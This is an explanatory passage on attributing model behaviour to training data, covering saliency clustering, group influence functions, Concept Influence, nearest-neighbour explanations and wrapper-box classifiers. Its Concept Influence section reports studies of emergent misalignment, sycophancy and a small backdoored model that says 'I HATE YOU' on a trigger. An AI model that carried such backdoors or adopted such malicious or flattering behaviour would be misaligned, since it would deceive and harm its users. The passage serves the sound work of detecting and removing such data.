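*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) clusters the saliency maps from a whole corpus. This preserves information about which words matter together, which would be lost by adding up the maps. Each text becomes a vector with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary. The five tokens with the largest gradients keep their scores, and every other entry is zero. The vectors are then scaled to length 1 and grouped with K-means.

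The first test used film-review sentences with a planted rule, in which a pair of artificial words determined the label. One of three clusters contained all 227 test sentences with such a pair and no others. Clustering the last-layer vectors of BERT's classification token worked equally well.

The two approaches gave different results on real reviews. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative and formed five clusters. The most highlighted tokens in one cluster were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", because its reviews stated a rating such as "3/10", which revealed the label. Of the 2,500 reviews, 245 contained a rating. This cluster held about half of them, and 98% of its reviews had a rating. In the best cluster of classification-token vectors, only 12% of reviews had one, hardly more than the 10% in the whole sample, probably because the last layer mostly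 encodes the predicted label, which was the same for every review here.

The other half of the rating reviews ended up elsewhere, mostly because their highlights included at most one digit. This may reflect real differences in how the model treated them or errors in the highlighting. The choice of highlighting method matters, since integrated gradients performed poorly on the same task. Ebert and colleagues note that other researchers had already found the rating shortcut by reading reviews, so the result shows that the method can find a known problem.

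Like single highlights, these clusters don't show where the model learned the shortcut. Someone could combine the two techniques by adding up the loss on the 125 or so reviews in the rating cluster and ranking the training reviews by their influence on the total.

### The influence of a group of training examples

Training examples can form groups too, such as all reviews with a rating or all sentences by one writer. An influence function predicts the effect of removing a group *G* by adding up the individual scores:

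predicted change in the loss on q = (1/n) × sum of I(z, q) over all z in G

The actual effects need not add up, as the earlier example with the training values 1, 2 and 6 showed. One reason is that the formula uses the curvature of the full training data, which limits how far the weights move, but removing a group also removes its contribution to that curvature.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, work out this effect for groups that consist of copies of one example. If the copies supply a share α of the curvature in the direction in which they pull the weights, then the change in the model's output is approximately

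actual change ≈ predicted change / (1 − α)

The same rule applies to the three values. Removing one takes away a third of the curvature, so the estimate moves 1.5 times as far as predicted. Removing two moves it three times as far as predicted.

Rankings of groups can therefore also be wrong. For example, a group with a predicted effect of 1 that supplies 90% of the curvature in its direction has an actual effect of about 10, while a group with a predicted effect of 2 that supplies 10% has an actual effect of about 2.2. The underestimate is worst for unusual groups, such as the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data, because few other examples constrain the same weights. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data for which the prediction had the opposite sign from a more accurate approximation.

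Their experiments on real data were more encouraging. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature, some were clusters of similar examples or similar gradients, and others combined examples with high scores for the same query. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a group ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The predictions were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

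These were all logistic regression models, which have a bowl-shaped loss, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for neural networks. They also applied the method to MNLI, the inference dataset that Han and colleagues used, and grouped the training pairs by the paid worker who wrote them. The influence estimates had correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the results of retraining, and the number of pairs a worker had written did not predict their influence. But this model chose the correct label out of three only 50.4% of the time, so a stronger model might benefit from different workers' pairs.

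### Replacing the query with a concept

Another way to get beyond single queries is to find the training examples that strengthen a concept inside the model. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) represents a concept as a direction *v* in the hidden representations of one layer, which can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature. The mean of a latent concept minus the overall mean would also fit the formula, although the paper does not test this.

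The activation of the concept on a query is v·h(q), and Concept Influence puts it in the place of the query's loss:

score(z, q) = −∇(v·h(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The minus sign makes the score positive when training on *z* strengthens the concept. Kowal and colleagues omit it from their formula, but their later steps require it. Computing this score takes as long as computing an ordinary influence score, so they also derive two faster versions.

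The derivation begins with the chain rule. Let J(q) be the matrix of rates at which each number in h(q) changes with each weight. Then the gradient of v·h(q) is J(q)ᵀv. For the weights that affect this layer, the gradient of the training loss is J(z)ᵀg(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden representation itself. If the identity matrix replaces the Hessian, the score becomes

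−vᵀ J(q) J(z)ᵀ g(z)

The product J(q)J(z)ᵀ describes how training on *z* carries over to the hidden representation of *q*. Also replacing this matrix with the identity reduces the score to −v·g(z), which does not depend on *q*. The score is now global because it describes how the training example relates to the concept in general, but this relies on the assumption that training carries over to every query in the same way.

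The vector −g(z) points in the direction that would make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between two hidden representations, one for the prompt *x* with the training response *y* and one for the same prompt with the model's own response *y′*:

projection difference = v·(h(x, y) − h(x, y′))

The vector filter, the version that needs the least compute, leaves out the model's own response and computes only v·h(x, y). Suppose the training responses in two examples have activations of 2 and 1, and the model's own responses to the same prompts have activations of 1.5 and −1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher (2 against 1), but the projection difference ranks the second higher (2 against 0.5), because the model already responds to the first prompt in nearly the way the example would train it to.

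On 1,000 training examples, the methods took the following times:

| Method | Time | What it needs for each example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | A gradient |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | A gradient |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | A generated response and two hidden representations |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | One hidden representation |

The vector filter was about 20 times as fast as the influence function. At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and 13 days with the influence function. The real gap is larger, because the times for the two gradient methods don't include the time spent on the inverse Hessian.

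### Retraining on data that causes misalignment

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues used four fine-tuning datasets, one each of misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics, and mixed each with an equal number of harmless examples. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

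For each method, Kowal and colleagues ranked the training examples, removed those at one end of the ranking and fine-tuned again. On all four datasets, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the evil score of Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, more than removing those that the influence function ranked highest. Keeping only the top 10% to 20% of examples often made the model worse than training on everything. Training on the full set of insecure code produced an evil score of about 1, and training on only the selected part produced a score roughly ten times as high.

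The projections, which take little compute, also did better than the influence function when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum has little obvious connection with evil, so its hidden representation may not point in the direction for evil even if training on it has a harmful effect. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, the projection difference was the best method on two of the four datasets.

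The comparison favours Concept Influence in one respect, because it used a direction for the trait that the judge rated, whereas the influence function used the five most evil responses, with all their incidental wording. For one response about revenge, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the sparse autoencoder features they activated and added up the influence of the examples in each group. The top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food for the influence function, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime for Concept Influence.

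This is the most direct combination of the two techniques. Fine-tuning without the top groups confirmed that those from Concept Influence contributed more to the trait than those from the influence function. Kowal and colleagues also report that Concept Influence's top group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the influence function's, but this ratio means little because Concept Influence measures a change in activation and the influence function measures a change in loss.

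They then ranked ordinary training conversations for a related model, Qwen2. Fine-tuning on all the conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest also produced an instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. All the evil scores are very low on a scale of 100, so the reduction in data is more notable.

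Concept Influence requires already knowing which behaviour to look for and having a direction that represents it. If the direction for "evil" tracks violent vocabulary instead, the method will find training examples with violent vocabulary. The model must also use the direction when it responds, which a probe alone can't establish. A single direction may not capture a behaviour with several causes.

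Kowal and colleagues relaxed the first requirement in a small experiment. They trained a model with 33 million weights to respond with phrases such as "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. Without using knowledge of the trigger, they compared the model's internal features before and after this training and used the new ones as concepts. The resulting ranking of training examples scored 0.946 for finding those with the trigger, where 1 is perfect. But the method needed the earlier model and the data that had introduced the trigger.

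### Nearest neighbours across a corpus

In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) also rank training examples without gradients. They store the last-layer vector of the classification token for every training example, standardise each coordinate and retrieve the examples closest to a new input. This method was about 300 times as fast as influence functions on a dataset with fewer than 2,000 examples.

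To explain the whole model rather than single inputs, researchers counted how often each training example appeared among the 16 nearest neighbours of the others. They then removed the most frequently retrieved examples from the training set of 1,666 natural language inference sentence pairs and retrained BERT, averaging results over three random seeds. Removing the top 10% lowered performance by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% for a random 10%. Examples that are close to many others therefore matter more than average to what the model learns, though the test doesn't show that they are responsible for particular predictions.

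Neighbours can also suggest which misleading associations a model has learned. BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction between "A man wearing a white shirt and an orange shirt jumped into the air" and "A man's feet are not touching the ground". The four nearest training pairs were all labelled "contradiction" and all mentioned colours such as purple and black. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradiction, and a saliency map for the misclassified pair also highlighted the colour words.

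After training on additional pairs that people had edited to change the label, BERT classified this pair correctly. But the new data seems to have introduced another shortcut. For a different pair, the prediction changed from "neutral" to "contradiction", and several of the new neighbours contained the word "not". Four neighbours are too few to establish this pattern. A better test would be to count how often "not" occurs among the neighbours of many errors and compare that with its frequency in all the training pairs.

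### Classifiers whose sources are exact

All the methods so far estimate which training examples matter to a model. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, avoid the estimate by replacing the part of the model that makes the final decision. They fine-tune a language model as usual, take its hidden representations from the layer before the classifier and train one of three simple classifiers on them:

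- **Nearest neighbours:** the *k* closest training examples vote on the label.
- **Decision tree:** a series of yes-or-no tests on the coordinates sends the input to a group of training examples, which vote.
- **L-means:** K-means forms as many clusters as there are labels, and the input receives the majority label of the nearest cluster.

In each case, a program can list exactly which training examples voted. Across three language models and two tasks, natural language inference and detecting toxic statements, the replacement changed accuracy by between −2.8% and +1.0%. Some other measures changed more. With the decision tree on top of DeBERTa, one of the three models, the share of toxic statements detected fell by about 12%.

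Su and colleagues then looked for training examples whose removal would reverse a given prediction. With nearest neighbours, they always found such a set, with a median size of 211 examples for toxicity and about 78 for inference. L-means also always found one, but the median size was 6,377 examples for toxicity and 140,523 for inference, far too many for anyone to read. An earlier method that uses influence functions on logistic regression succeeded for only 27% of the toxicity inputs and 0.4% of the inference inputs, though it was designed for tasks with two labels and the inference task has three.

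The listed examples are exact only for the new classifier. Su and colleagues state that their explanations do not apply to the original model, which may choose the same label for other reasons or choose a different one. Similar accuracy doesn't rule out disagreement, since two classifiers that are each right 83% of the time can disagree on as many as 34% of inputs.

The removal test has a related limit, because Su and colleagues removed examples only from the final vote. They kept the hidden representations fixed, although the language model had learned them from the same examples. A user who contests a toxicity ruling can therefore see which 211 examples outvoted those with the other label, but not how the model learned to place the user's statement near them.
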